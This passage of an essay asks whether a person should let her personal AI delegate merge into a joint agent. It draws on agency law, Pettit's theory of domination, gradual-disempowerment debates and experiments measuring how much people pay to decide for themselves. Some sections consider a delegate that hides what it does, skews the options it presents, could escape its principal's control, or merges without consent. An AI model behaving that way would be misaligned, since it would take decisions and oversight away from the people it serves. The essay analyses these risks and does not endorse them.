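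Prude's contract is less drastic than a merger because it covers one book, so he knows what he is giving up and what he gets for it. Ana would be giving up decisions about jobs that do not exist yet and people she has not met, so she can hardly judge what each is worth to her. She may also be under similar pressure to agree. Prude agrees to read only because Lewd will read if he doesn't, and Ana might agree to merge only because everybody else is merging and her own delegate would be left to bargain with a much stronger agent. Her consent would then show that merging was better for her than being left out, but she might still prefer that nobody had merged.

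## What a person still decides once an AI delegate acts for her

The case for refusing a merger depends on Ana making her own decisions now. But her delegate discarded nearly every job on offer before she saw her five plans, and once she picks a plan, it will find the flat, negotiate the shifts and book the removal van. A critic could say that she has already handed her life to a machine, so she loses nothing more by switching to another.

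### The objection, step by step

The critic's argument runs as follows:

1. Ana's delegate settles most of the matters in her life.
2. A person who lets someone else settle a matter has given up deciding it.
3. Once she has given up deciding a matter, her self-determination does not depend on who settles it.
4. Merging therefore costs her no self-determination.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which cover only most of a person's choices. Suppose Ana's move to the coast involves 1,000 choices, and her delegate makes 990 of them. The ten left to her may include which town, which job and whether to go at all. She may not care who makes the other 990, but a merger could take those ten from her too.

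People can also delegate only part of a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe several ways delegation varies, including how broad the task is, how much freedom the agent has, how often someone checks on it, and whether anyone can undo the results. Telling a delegate to book the 9.15 train gives it a much narrower task and much less freedom than telling it to arrange a good life.

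Even decisions about life and death can be shared in this way. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people each trained an AI agent to decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate them if they could no longer speak for themselves. Over five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life, the agent and its trainer agreed 86.7 per cent of the time. Participants suggested different roles for the agent, including a tool for working out their wishes, a legal tool for defending those wishes, and a proxy whose decisions a human would sign off. The group was small and the emergencies were imaginary, but the range of answers shows that people can delegate a decision without giving it up completely.

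### The powers that a principal keeps

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors, rejects the second premise. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI. The standard American summary of agency law defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A person can therefore hand over a task and still control it, and an agent that nobody controlled would not fit the definition.

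Ana can keep five powers over a delegate of her own. She can set its aims, change them when she changes her mind, and give it instructions. A human agent would have to follow those instructions if they were lawful. Instructions always leave gaps. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying what to sell or to whom. The law expects an agent to make a reasonable judgment about what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Some computer scientists propose building AI agents that remain unsure of their principal's goals, because such agents are more likely to ask.

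A veto lets Ana stop a particular action if she hears of it in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete. Too many requests for approval would also make a veto useless. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person can oversee only so many AI agents before getting tired and making mistakes. If Ana's delegate asked her about all 1,000 choices, she would soon approve them without reading them.

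If she is unhappy with the delegate, she can replace it. The delegate can also be loyal to her alone. A human agent must not help the other side in a deal, assist the principal's competitors or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Kolt warns that AI agents do not show this loyalty by default, because the companies that build the most advanced ones seek profit.

Ana does not have to use these powers constantly to have them. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, distinguishes active control from standby control. A doorkeeper who lets everyone through, but could shut the door at any time, has standby control over who enters. Pettit uses the idea to show that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, but it also supports Ana's case. If she lets her delegate arrange her shifts and could step in whenever she liked, she has standby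 control over them. This seems to me the best answer to the critic, because it covers the 990 choices as well as the ten.

However, a person has standby control only if she is actually able to interfere. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that someone who doesn't know she has the means to interfere lacks the power to do so. By the same standard, if Ana's delegate turns down an interview and she has no way of finding out, she does not control that decision.

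### Following orders or using judgement

An AI delegate could follow Ana's preferences or its own judgement. It would save her little work if it did only what she told it, but it would leave her little to decide if it relied wholly on its own judgement. Political theorists have long argued over the same problem with elected representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that they call a representative who follows constituents' preferences a "delegate" and one who follows his or her own judgement a "trustee".

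Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book is the usual starting point for this debate, thought that theorists should not explain the tension away. She wanted citizens to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the people represented. On this view, Ana's delegate may use a good deal of judgement, as long as Ana can still act for herself. The critic's case is strongest if she has told it to do whatever it thinks best, since she then seems to have made only one decision. But she can withdraw that instruction tomorrow and start giving detailed orders.

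Even a delegate with this much freedom could not merge on its own initiative if it had to follow agency law. Kolt explains that an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. Merging goes further than appointing a subagent, so the delegate has at least as much reason to ask Ana first.

A joint agent, by contrast, has to act as a trustee when its principals disagree. If Ana and Carl each tell it to get them the seaside job, it cannot obey both, so it can only treat their instructions as evidence of what each wants and weigh the two. In *The Concept of Representation*, Pitkin describes the politician Edmund Burke's view that representatives serve interests with an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". The weighted sum of Ana's and Carl's preferences is a little like that. No particular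 person wants that total, and the joint agent can pursue it without taking orders from anyone.

### The same powers under a joint agent

| Power | With a delegate of her own | With a joint agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Ana sets them alone | Her aims are one term in the sum |
| Giving instructions | The delegate follows them if they are lawful | The joint agent weighs them against other people's |
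| Vetoing an action | She can, if she hears of it in time | She can only if the terms of the merger say so |
| Dismissing the agent | She can do it alone | She cannot, unless the terms say so |
| Undivided loyalty | Possible | Impossible where principals' interests conflict |

Ana would keep some of her ability to set her own aims. A joint agent could track her tastes as they changed, but if it fixed its combined goals on the day of the merger, it would go on serving the tastes she had then.

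A person's power to dismiss her delegate is harder to preserve. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai doubts that an AI that people can shut down or change could merge even with another such AI, unless both are correctable "in the same way". Ana's and Carl's delegates would have this problem even if both were perfectly obedient, because each obeys a different person. If either person could switch off the joint agent, Ana could end Carl's arrangements along with her own. If switching it off took both of them, Ana could not dismiss it without Carl's agreement.

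Dai offers the remark tentatively, and a merger might avoid the problem it raises with carefully written vetoes or exit rights. But Dai also thinks the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness. If so, principals who insist on being able to dismiss their delegates may be at a disadvantage, because their delegates will be competing with agents that have merged.

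An agent cannot give undivided loyalty to principals who want incompatible things. Agency law allows several "coprincipals" to appoint one agent for the same transaction, and this works well for a couple selling their house, who both want a high price. But Ana and Carl are rivals for a job at the hospital by the sea. Suppose that the hospital would be equally happy with either of them, and that Ana has admitted to her delegate that she could live with the village job. The seaside job is worth 70 to her and the village job 50, so she would lose 20 by taking the village job. A delegate loyal only to Ana would keep this to itself, whereas a joint agent would use it to decide who gets the seaside job. If Carl stood to lose 25 by missing that job, a joint agent that weighted the two equally would give it to him.

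This may well be the fairer result, and a joint agent could be scrupulously honest with both of them. But it would be impartial, as a judge should be, so Ana would no longer have anyone on her side.

### One vote among a million

If a joint agent serves a million other people besides Ana, her influence on it may look like that of one voter in a large electorate. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, says that two voters have equal influence if each has the same chance of deciding the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that a million other voters tie, so that Ana's vote decides, is about

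√(2 / (*π* × 1,000,000)) ≈ 0.0008

or 1 in 1,250. Kolodny admits that the assumption is "utterly artificial". If each of the others is 51 per cent likely to support the same side, her chance is effectively zero.

With a delegate of her own, Ana alone decides what it should aim for and whether to shut it down. If she shared a joint agent with other principals and they voted on these questions, she would be only one of the voters.

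In everyday matters, she does better under a weighted sum than under a vote, because the sum reflects how strongly people feel. If nobody else minds which town she lives in, she gets the town she wants. In a referendum on where she should live, people who barely cared could outvote her.

Many small losses to other people can still outweigh a larger gain to Ana. Suppose the seaside job is worth 10 more to her than a job at a clinic elsewhere, but if she takes it, 1,000 people wait slightly longer at the clinic and each lose 0.02. Their losses total 20, so a joint agent that weights everyone equally sends her to the clinic. If she had her own delegate, those people could ask her to give up the seaside job, or offer to pay her, and she could refuse.

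### The kind master

Pettit's generous oil-rich ruler resembles a kindly slave master in ancient Rome. Philosophers in the republican tradition say that even a slave whose master let him do almost anything he liked was unfree, because he needed his master's permission. Pettit calls this condition domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. A modern example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but happens to be tolerant.

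Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues goals, guided by its picture of its surroundings. Companies and states qualify, and a capable AI delegate presumably would too. So Ana's delegate may already be a master, though a kind one. It removes options by deciding which plans she sees, and it could describe the mountain village so drearily that she would never choose it. She can dismiss the delegate, but nearly everything she knows about its work comes from it.

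The gap in ability may also make her reluctant to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in experience can stop junior crew from speaking up. Ana has formal authority over her delegate, but she may feel like the junior one. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worries about people who own a vast machine economy on paper but do not understand it. He compares their position to that of a "useless head of state".

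Even so, a delegate does not dominate a person just because it is able to interfere with her choices. On Pettit's account, a hindrance doesn't reduce her freedom if it is subject to her own will. If Ana tells her delegate to hide any job with night shifts, it removes options on her orders. It dominates her when it selects her options as it sees fit and she cannot find out or stop it. If it might one day escape her control, she faces a risk of domination but is not yet dominated, because Pettit distinguishes a power that an agent has now from one that it might acquire.

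Ana could guard against both by having an independent AI check her delegate's work. She would also need other delegates to switch to. A proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) would help with this by requiring AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the version most faithful to its user.

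A joint agent looks more like a master, since Ana could not dismiss it alone. Its defenders could reply that, on Pettit's account, the state interferes with everyone but need not dominate them. Pettit's test is whether people who dislike a decision, such as building a prison near their homes, have reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile or indifferent will. A joint agent that applied the agreed weights might seem to pass, but Pettit thinks citizens have this assurance because they share control of the state equally, through elections, courts and protest. If the weighted sum is fixed permanently, the principals have no such control after the merger. Pettit also objects to a state that stops its citizens from leaving, and a joint agent that holds all its principals' assets could make leaving very difficult.

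Kolodny thinks the republicans are wrong about why it is bad to have a master. He thinks it is bad because it makes you another person's inferior, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is a category mistake. If the same is true of ranking her below an AI, a joint agent would not make Ana anyone's inferior unless some group of people controlled it. This is a good reply to anyone who finds a merger humiliating, but it doesn't answer Ana's objection, which is to losing the decision.

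Some people would not mind having a kind master. A commenter on Kulveit's post about AI representatives considers the relationship between pets and their owners a good model for a future with advanced AI, since pets live well despite being dependent. Pettit's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with that dependence, but it does explain why others find the prospect repellent even if they would be well cared for.

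### Whether personal delegates keep people in power

Ana's powers over her delegate would matter little if the delegate could get nothing done. Greenblatt thinks most of the worry that people will lose power as their labour loses its value would be resolved if everyone had, early enough, a competitive, loyal AI representative that gave advice and acted at their direction. People could then invest as shrewdly as anyone else, and their representatives would warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt is less sure that good representatives would arrive in time.

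Commenters on the post objected that corporate lawyers and government departments will get more out of AI than ordinary people will, until it is so good that the user's skill no longer matters. They also noted that a government might require every representative to be loyal to its laws first, and then rewrite the laws. One critic asked what a representative could do for a worker who had lost her job to robots and had nothing left to bargain with. Another commenter replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that some of them would defend such a system against the rest.

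In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, posted a few days later, Kulveit accepts that representatives would help at the margin, but argues that companies and states would have them too. At present, companies rely on human brains, just as their customers do, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit a company. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to the most powerful one a company could buy. Even if the AIs were equally capable, those working for a company would share information and a common aim, while personal ones would serve people who wanted different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

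This is a prediction, and Kulveit says there is still no good theory of how differences in ability affect bargaining between AIs. Kulveit's research group tried to study this experimentally but had to scale back the work for lack of money. A commenter countered that personal representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators.

If Kulveit is right, Ana could keep all five powers over her delegate while it could do less and less for her. This might be a reason to merge, because a joint agent for ordinary people could coordinate as smoothly as a company's AIs. Ana would exchange full control of a weak agent for a small share of control over a strong one. Workers make a similar exchange when they join a union, and Pettit counts the right to unionise as a protection against domination. But a union negotiates mainly about work, and its members can usually leave.

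### How independent a delegate has to be

The critic is right about some delegates. If Ana's delegate takes no instructions, conceals what it does and cannot be replaced, she already decides none of the matters it handles, so merging would not reduce her control over them. Merging might even be an improvement, since a joint agent would at least follow a formula she had agreed to.

Merging is a further loss of self-determination only if her own delegate answers to her and is independent of other principals and of the company that made it. The delegate may be far cleverer than she is and rarely consult her. She only needs to be able to change what it does, without anyone else's consent, on some matter that she cares about deciding and knows enough about to step in. A joint agent that weighs her instructions against everyone else's does not leave her this power.

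How much she loses depends on how many such matters there are and how much they mean to her. If she now reads her five plans carefully and picks one, she loses that choice. If she has told her delegate to pick for her and never looks at the plans, she loses only the ability to start choosing again, and she may not think that is worth ten units.

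## Experiments on whether people pay to decide for themselves

Whether Ana should give up ten units to keep her own delegate depends on how much she values deciding, which has so far been an unknown in a formula. Economists have tried to measure this value by offering people money to let someone else decide. The control premium is the expected gain a person gives up to keep a decision. In several experiments most people paid one, which supports the first premise of the case for refusing, that some people value deciding for its own sake. But the premiums were often small, and many people paid to avoid deciding.

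### Why keeping a decision proves little

Suppose a bank offers to pick Ana's pension fund for free, and she says no. She may like running her own savings. But she may also believe that she picks better funds than the bank, suspect that it will steer her towards its own products, or fear the regret she would feel if it chose badly. (Regret can also lead people to let the bank choose, since they then have somebody else to blame.) Her refusal looks the same in every case, but only the first reason is about deciding for its own sake.

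Asking people how much they value control doesn't show how much they value it for its own sake. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, point out that any decision a survey question brings to mind probably has consequences, and that people differ in how much they think they would gain by making it themselves.

An experimenter therefore has to make the results equally good for a person whether or not she decides. One way is to ask her on what terms she would be equally happy to decide or to hand the decision over. Another is to let her choose between options she likes equally.

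### The delegation game

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked Swiss participants on what terms they would give up the right to decide. Two people play a game. One of them, the principal, starts with the right to decide and can give it to the other, the agent. Whoever decides picks one of two risky projects and a level of effort between 0 and 100, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs money, and only the person who decides pays for it.

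In one version, the principal earns 220 points if her favourite project succeeds, 190 if the agent's favourite succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of *e* costs 0.01*e*² points. Both players commit to a project and an effort before they know who will decide. The principal also sets a minimum effort. If the agent has committed to at least that much, the agent decides. Otherwise, the principal does.

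The minimum effort she sets shows the point at which she would be equally happy keeping the decision or handing it over. If she sets it too high, she may keep a decision she would rather hand over, and if she sets it too low, she may lose one she would rather keep. She doesn't have to trust the agent or guess how hard the agent will work, because the decision passes to the agent only if the agent has already committed to enough effort.

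A principal who cares only about her average earnings should demand a minimum effort of 40 from the agent before handing over the decision. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points. She then gets 184 points with a 60 per cent chance and 64 with a 40 per cent chance, or 136 on average. If the agent decides and puts in an effort of 40, she gets 190 points with a 40 per cent chance and 100 with a 60 per cent chance, which is also 136 on average. If she demands 60 instead, she hands over the decision only when she would average at least 154 points, and she turns away agents who would have earned her up to 17 points more than she earns by deciding.

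Averages ignore her attitude to risk, though, and she may also care what the agent earns. The second part of the experiment allows for both. The same principals put a price on lotteries that reproduced their own choices in the game, without being told where the lotteries came from. For each one, a principal stated the smallest certain payment that she would accept in its place. One lottery had the payoffs she would face if she kept the decision, and another had the payoffs she would face if she handed it over at exactly her minimum effort. Each also paid another participant what the other player would have earned. The control premium is the difference between the two prices:

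premium = price of the lottery from handing over − price of the lottery from keeping control

Someone who values only the payoffs should price the two lotteries equally, because she was indifferent between them in the game. If she puts a higher price on the lottery that results from handing over the decision, she must have wanted extra compensation for losing it. In the example, a principal who demands an effort of 60 and prices each lottery at its average payoff has a premium of 154 − 136 = 18 points.

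Bartling and his co-authors measured the premium for 69 principals over ten games. It averaged 16.7 per cent and was positive for 83 per cent of them. It was about twice as large in the games with high stakes, so people still valued control when more money was involved. It was smaller when the principal's and the agent's interests conflicted. This is evidence that distrust does not explain the premium, because people have more reason to distrust an agent who wants something different.

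Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) replicated the experiment and extended it to teams, with and without conflicts of interest among their members. A member who helps keep a decision for her team still has to share it with the others, so in that respect she is more like a principal of a joint agent than like someone who decides alone.

Bartling and his co-authors acknowledge an important gap in their evidence. A principal who keeps the decision also determines what the agent earns, so the design cannot distinguish whether she enjoys having power over another person or dislikes being subject to someone else's decision. In a footnote they mention the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo and SmithKline, which fell through in 1998 over who would run the combined company. Executives in that position want authority over thousands of other people, whereas Ana wants to decide where she herself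 will live and has no wish to plan Carl's life.

### Handing the decision to a machine

We could learn little about Ana from the premium if it came from wanting power over other people or from not wanting to be under their power. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested whether it did by varying who received the decision. They repeated the Swiss game at two universities in France and two in Japan, and analysed the choices of 274 principals.

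Some principals faced a human agent, as before. Others faced a computer program, with nobody else affected by the outcome. In a third version, the program made the decisions but a passive human partner received the agent's payoff. The program always chose the project that paid the agent's side more, and it picked its effort at random. The average premiums, in points, were:

| Who decides if the principal doesn't | France | Japan |
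|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | 37 | 41 |
| A program, with a passive human partner | 42 | 31 |

A principal who faces only a program has no power over another person and isn't subject to anyone else's will, so her premium can come only from what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Adding the passive partner gives her power over someone, so the premium should rise if she enjoys power. Replacing the program with a person makes her subject to someone else's will, so the premium should rise again if she dislikes that.

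In France neither change had a significant effect on the premium. In Japan both lowered it, although the evidence is weak. Self-reliance was the only motive that clearly raised the premium in either country. Across the two countries and three versions, principals valued the lottery from handing over control 13 to 25 per cent more than the one from keeping it, and 89 per cent of them priced it higher on average.

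These principals still paid to keep the decision when the alternative was a machine. This supports Ana's case, because it suggests that people can mind losing a decision even when no other person takes it from them, and a joint agent is not a person. But the program was crude and chose its effort at random. The principals might have been less willing to pay if the machine had served them well.

The order of events in the game also matters. Principals named their terms for handing over after they had chosen a project and an effort, so handing over meant scrapping their own decision. In an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, people had not yet chosen when they named a price for having their own choice carried out. They paid for independence from others, but neither power nor freedom of choice was a significant motive. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that wanting to carry out a decision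 already made may crowd out the wish for independence. A joint agent would usually plan Ana's life before she had made up her mind, which is more like the earlier experiment. If that experiment is the better guide, her objection might weaken when no other person is in charge.

### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that more directly removes the expected gain from choosing. They first found two lotteries that a person liked equally, then asked what she would pay to choose between them.

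One lottery stays the same throughout, paying 1,600 points with a 75 per cent chance and 600 with a 25 per cent chance, for an average of 1,350. The other pays 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. The participant chooses between them ten times, and after each choice a computer changes the larger prize to learn as much as possible about where her preference switches. Some of the later choices check whether she is consistent. The procedure ends with a larger prize at which she should have no preference between the lotteries.

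In each of ten further decisions, she can pay a stated price to choose between the two lotteries herself, or let an anonymous participant choose for her. The other participant receives a fixed payment, so they have no reason to choose badly. The price can be negative, in which case she receives a bonus for making the choice herself. If she cared only about results, she would hand over the choice whenever keeping it cost money and keep it whenever doing so earned a bonus.

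In the experiment's formula, choosing for oneself is worth *U* + *d* − *p* and handing over the choice is worth *U*, where *U* is the value of either lottery and *p* is the price. The term *d* resembles the term in Ana's formula that counts only if she makes the choice herself. But the person who chooses also has two options to pick from, so in Ana's terms the experiment measures *a* + *d*, the value of a second option plus the value of deciding.

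Freundt and colleagues ran the main experiment online and repeated it with students in a laboratory. They also ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the other participant.

| | Online, a person decides | Students, a person decides | Online, a coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Average premium, in points | 67 | 43 | 33 |
| Premium as a share of 1,350 points | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
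| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Paid not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

The average online premium is much smaller than the 16.7 per cent in the Swiss game. Freundt and colleagues think this is because their method separates the wish to choose from other motives, such as a dislike of unknown odds. Premiums also varied widely. The people who paid to choose gave up 184 points on average, or 14 per cent of what the lottery was worth, and those who paid not to choose gave up 119 points, or 9 per cent. The median for the whole group was only 12 points, less than 1 per cent, so the typical participant barely cared who chose.

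These results mean little if the lotteries were not really equally good. The researchers excluded another 370 people from the original online sample because the procedure could not locate their point of indifference. Of the remaining participants, 743 made the final choice themselves, and they split almost evenly, with 49.3 per cent taking the fixed lottery. The premium was slightly higher, at 5.6 per cent, among the 49 per cent of participants whose answers were most consistent, although the researchers estimated that these participants could gain less than 1 per cent by choosing well. Trust in other people was unrelated to the premium, so neither expected gain nor distrust explains much of it.

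Regret is harder to rule out. Two lotteries can be equally attractive beforehand and still turn out very differently. Someone who gets 600 points may feel worse if a stranger picked the lottery, and may pay to avoid that feeling. Freundt and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that taking part in a choice may change how people experience its result. On this explanation, people pay because of how they will feel about the outcome, and may not value choosing itself.

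They also discuss whether attitudes to randomness could explain the results. Some people like to leave a choice between equally good options to chance, while others dislike it. A stranger's unpredictable choice is a little like a random draw, so some people may have paid to avoid randomness and others to get it. The experiment cannot rule this out, but randomness cannot easily explain why the premium was twice as large with a stranger as with a coin. The difference suggests that people particularly dislike having another person choose for them.

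That seems to conflict with the results from France and Japan, where replacing the person with a program did not reduce the premium significantly. One possible reason is that people who let a coin decide between two lotteries may still feel in charge, since they have chosen a fifty-fifty mixture of the two. The program in the other experiment picked a project and an effort the principal might never have picked.

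A joint agent would differ from both the coin and the program. It would have a purpose, as a person does, but no will of its own beyond the agreed sum. Ana would probably object to it more than to a coin. We can't tell from these experiments whether she would object to it as much as she would to another person.

### Who wants to choose

Few of the characteristics Freundt and colleagues recorded predicted who would pay. Men paid more than women on average, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks paid more than cautious people. The premium was unrelated to scores on several standard psychological questionnaires, including measures of how much control people feel they have over their lives and how much they want. So people who say they like to be in control don't reliably pay more for it, at least when choosing between two lotteries.

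Differences between countries appear to be larger. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured the same preference in large samples of the general population in nine countries. The preference was widespread, but its strength varied starkly by country. Within countries, people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference for choosing.

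Freundt and Herz found no link between how much people in a country value choice and measures of the country's individualism. They did find suggestive evidence of a link with power distance, a measure of how people in a country regard hierarchy. Companies' willingness to let local managers make decisions also varied with how much people valued choice. Nine countries are too few to establish such a pattern, but the differences between them are a reason not to assume that the Swiss premium applies to people in general.

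In an experiment by the economists Grüner and Rohde, by contrast, the average person would pay not to choose, although about 41 per cent valued choice. This conflicts with the other results less than it first seems, because every experiment that looked for people who avoid choosing has found many of them, and a modest change in their number or in how much they pay can reverse the average result.

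In Ana's formula, *a* + *d* is positive for people who pay to choose and negative for those who pay to avoid choosing. Most payers will pay only up to a certain price. In the online experiment, 30 of the 1,422 participants accepted every price they faced, from a range that went up to 600 points. These 30 come closest to the formal type who puts having options ahead of results.

We can infer little from an average premium about whether any particular person should merge. If one person would give up ten units to decide and another would give up ten to avoid deciding, the average is zero, even though the first has a reason to refuse a joint agent and the second has an extra reason to welcome one. The experiments also measure only what people prefer, and a preference for deciding might be a mistake.

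### Bargaining with an AI adviser or delegate

None of these studies involved a capable AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but they had to find such trades without knowing what the chips were worth to the others.

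In one game, each player could ask an adviser to suggest a move, then accept or change it. In another, each could draft a move and ask a coach to comment on it. In the third, each could have a delegate make the move, but could not overrule it. All three assistants used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could play any turn without help.

When asked which kind of help they would want if they played again, 44 per cent of players chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent no AI. Yet groups did best with access to delegates. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Access to delegates raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6.

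Only the gain from delegates was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The chance of seeing a gain at least this large if delegates made no difference was 3.3 per cent before the correction and 10 per cent after it, so the evidence for an advantage is suggestive but not conclusive.

Zhu and colleagues think the adviser helped less because people did not always take its advice. Players requested it for 55 per cent of their offers and changed about three in ten of the suggestions they received, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent of players with a coach changed their offer after reading its comments. Yet trades proposed with the adviser's help were about as numerous as those proposed by delegates, and created nearly as much value. The difference came from the trades that players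 proposed by themselves, which created about 16 per cent more value in games with delegates than in games with the adviser. The researchers think this happened because the delegates' offers improved the bargaining for everyone.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the AI bargained better than most people, so a player who preferred the adviser may have thought she was protecting her earnings. We therefore can't assume that the 8.4 points were a control premium, an amount people knowingly gave up to have the last word. People who trusted AI more before the game also used it more, as we would expect if distrust held the others back.

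Zhu and colleagues favour algorithm aversion as the explanation, meaning a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they do better than people. Earlier research found that this reluctance weakens when people can modify an algorithm's output, which would explain why the adviser was popular. Some players' comments support this. One liked the adviser because "I still have full control", while another wanted no AI because they did not trust it. Someone who preferred the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision", which sounds more like the people who paid not to choose between lotteries.

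Some players may also have ignored good advice because they were short of time. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the model took more than ten of them to respond. Players who used the adviser had to read its suggestion in the time left, while the delegate acted on its own.

Both the adviser and the delegate worked for one player, so the study compares two ways of using a personal AI, not a personal AI with a joint one. It is more relevant to what Ana wants from her own delegate. If she is like most of these players, she will want to see its plans before it acts. That would be hard for a joint agent to offer whenever its plans for one person depend on everyone else's.

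Unlike the lottery experiments, the study also raises the question of whether a player's wish for control left other people worse off too. In games with access to delegates, players who never used AI for their own offers still gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier experiment without AI. The difference falls just short of statistical significance even before correction, and these players may have been unusually good bargainers. But if delegates do improve what everyone else can get, a person who refuses to use one also leaves others with less.

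### Which tasks people would hand to an AI

People may be happy to let an AI book a train but still want to handle a quarrel with a friend themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. It covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from finding recipes to emotional support, and each person considered one task from each area. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

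Participants wanted to hand over more to AI in communication and travel than in physical health, mental health and professional work. Those who trusted the AI, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money tended to want to hand over more. Those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task tended to want to hand over less, even after the researchers allowed for trust and the other factors. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once these factors were taken into account.

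The worry about fulfilment is the closest the survey comes to an intrinsic value of choice, but it is at least as much about doing a task as about deciding on it. Someone who loves cooking may want to chop the vegetables herself and not mind who picks the recipe. Conversely, Ana could let movers carry every box to the coast and still care a great deal about having chosen the town.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some help how the AI should do the task. They describe the answers as favouring "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. The answers show a wish to stay involved more clearly than a wish for the final say. In about 66 per cent of them, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them. In 48 per cent, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, and some answers included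 both requests. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the AI did.

That low figure might mean that few people care about having the final say, or that people take it for granted, as most of us would if we asked an assistant to book a hotel. People answer an open-ended question with what comes to mind, and they rarely think to ask for a power they have always had.

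The reluctance to hand over health decisions is also hard to interpret because an error in a diagnosis does more harm than an error in a holiday booking, so people might want to keep medical decisions only for safety. The survey asked them to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, but not to assume it would do it as well as they or their doctor could. Respondents also didn't have to give up anything for their answers. Questionnaires about control failed to predict who would pay in the lottery experiments, so it would be unwise to treat these answers as a measure of how much people would sacrifice.

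### From small lotteries to a merger

No experiment so far has offered people a merged representative. The nearest evidence comes from games played for points worth very little money. A French principal's premium of 41 points amounted to about one euro, and the average online premium of 67 points was less than seven pence. People may pay seven pence to decide for themselves but refuse to pay a month's wages. The Swiss premium grew in step with the stakes, but it was tested only at stakes that a university laboratory can afford.

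Using percentages doesn't solve this, because utility has no natural zero and a percentage of it is therefore meaningless. The seaside job is worth 70 units to Ana, and 5 per cent of that is 3.5, which is too little to justify giving up ten units. The Swiss figure of 16.7 per cent would come to 11.7, which is enough. If we added 200 to the value of every plan, Ana would still rank all plans and all lotteries over them as before, and the joint agent's plan would still be better by ten. But 5 per cent of 270 is 13.5, so even the smaller percentage would then justify refusing. To find her premium in her own units, someone would have to ask her how much better a plan would need to be before she let the joint agent choose it.

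Her answer might well be higher than the experiments suggest. A choice between two equally attractive lotteries doesn't reflect who a person is, and nobody has to answer for it. Choosing where to live and what work to do is part of what makes Ana's life her own. The experiments also take away only one decision from people who make hundreds of others every week. Freundt and colleagues note that if choosing is like other goods, each further choice may be worth less than the one before, so a person's premium would depend on how many choices she already has. A merger could take away most of Ana's important decisions at once, and by the same reasoning she would value the last few she had left far more than the first ones she lost.

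But real decisions are also harder to make than a choice between lotteries, which takes a few seconds. Someone choosing a career can lose sleep over it for months, and afterwards she may worry that she chose wrongly. The share of people who want to avoid such decisions may therefore be higher than the 27 per cent who paid to avoid picking a lottery.

Another difference is that someone who hands over a choice in the lottery experiments gets a result no better than one she could have chosen herself, whereas a merged representative would get Ana a plan that her own delegate could not arrange. The experiments must hold the result fixed to measure the value of choosing on its own, so they cannot show whether people still care who decides after they have seen how much better the alternative is, or after they have lived with it for a few years.

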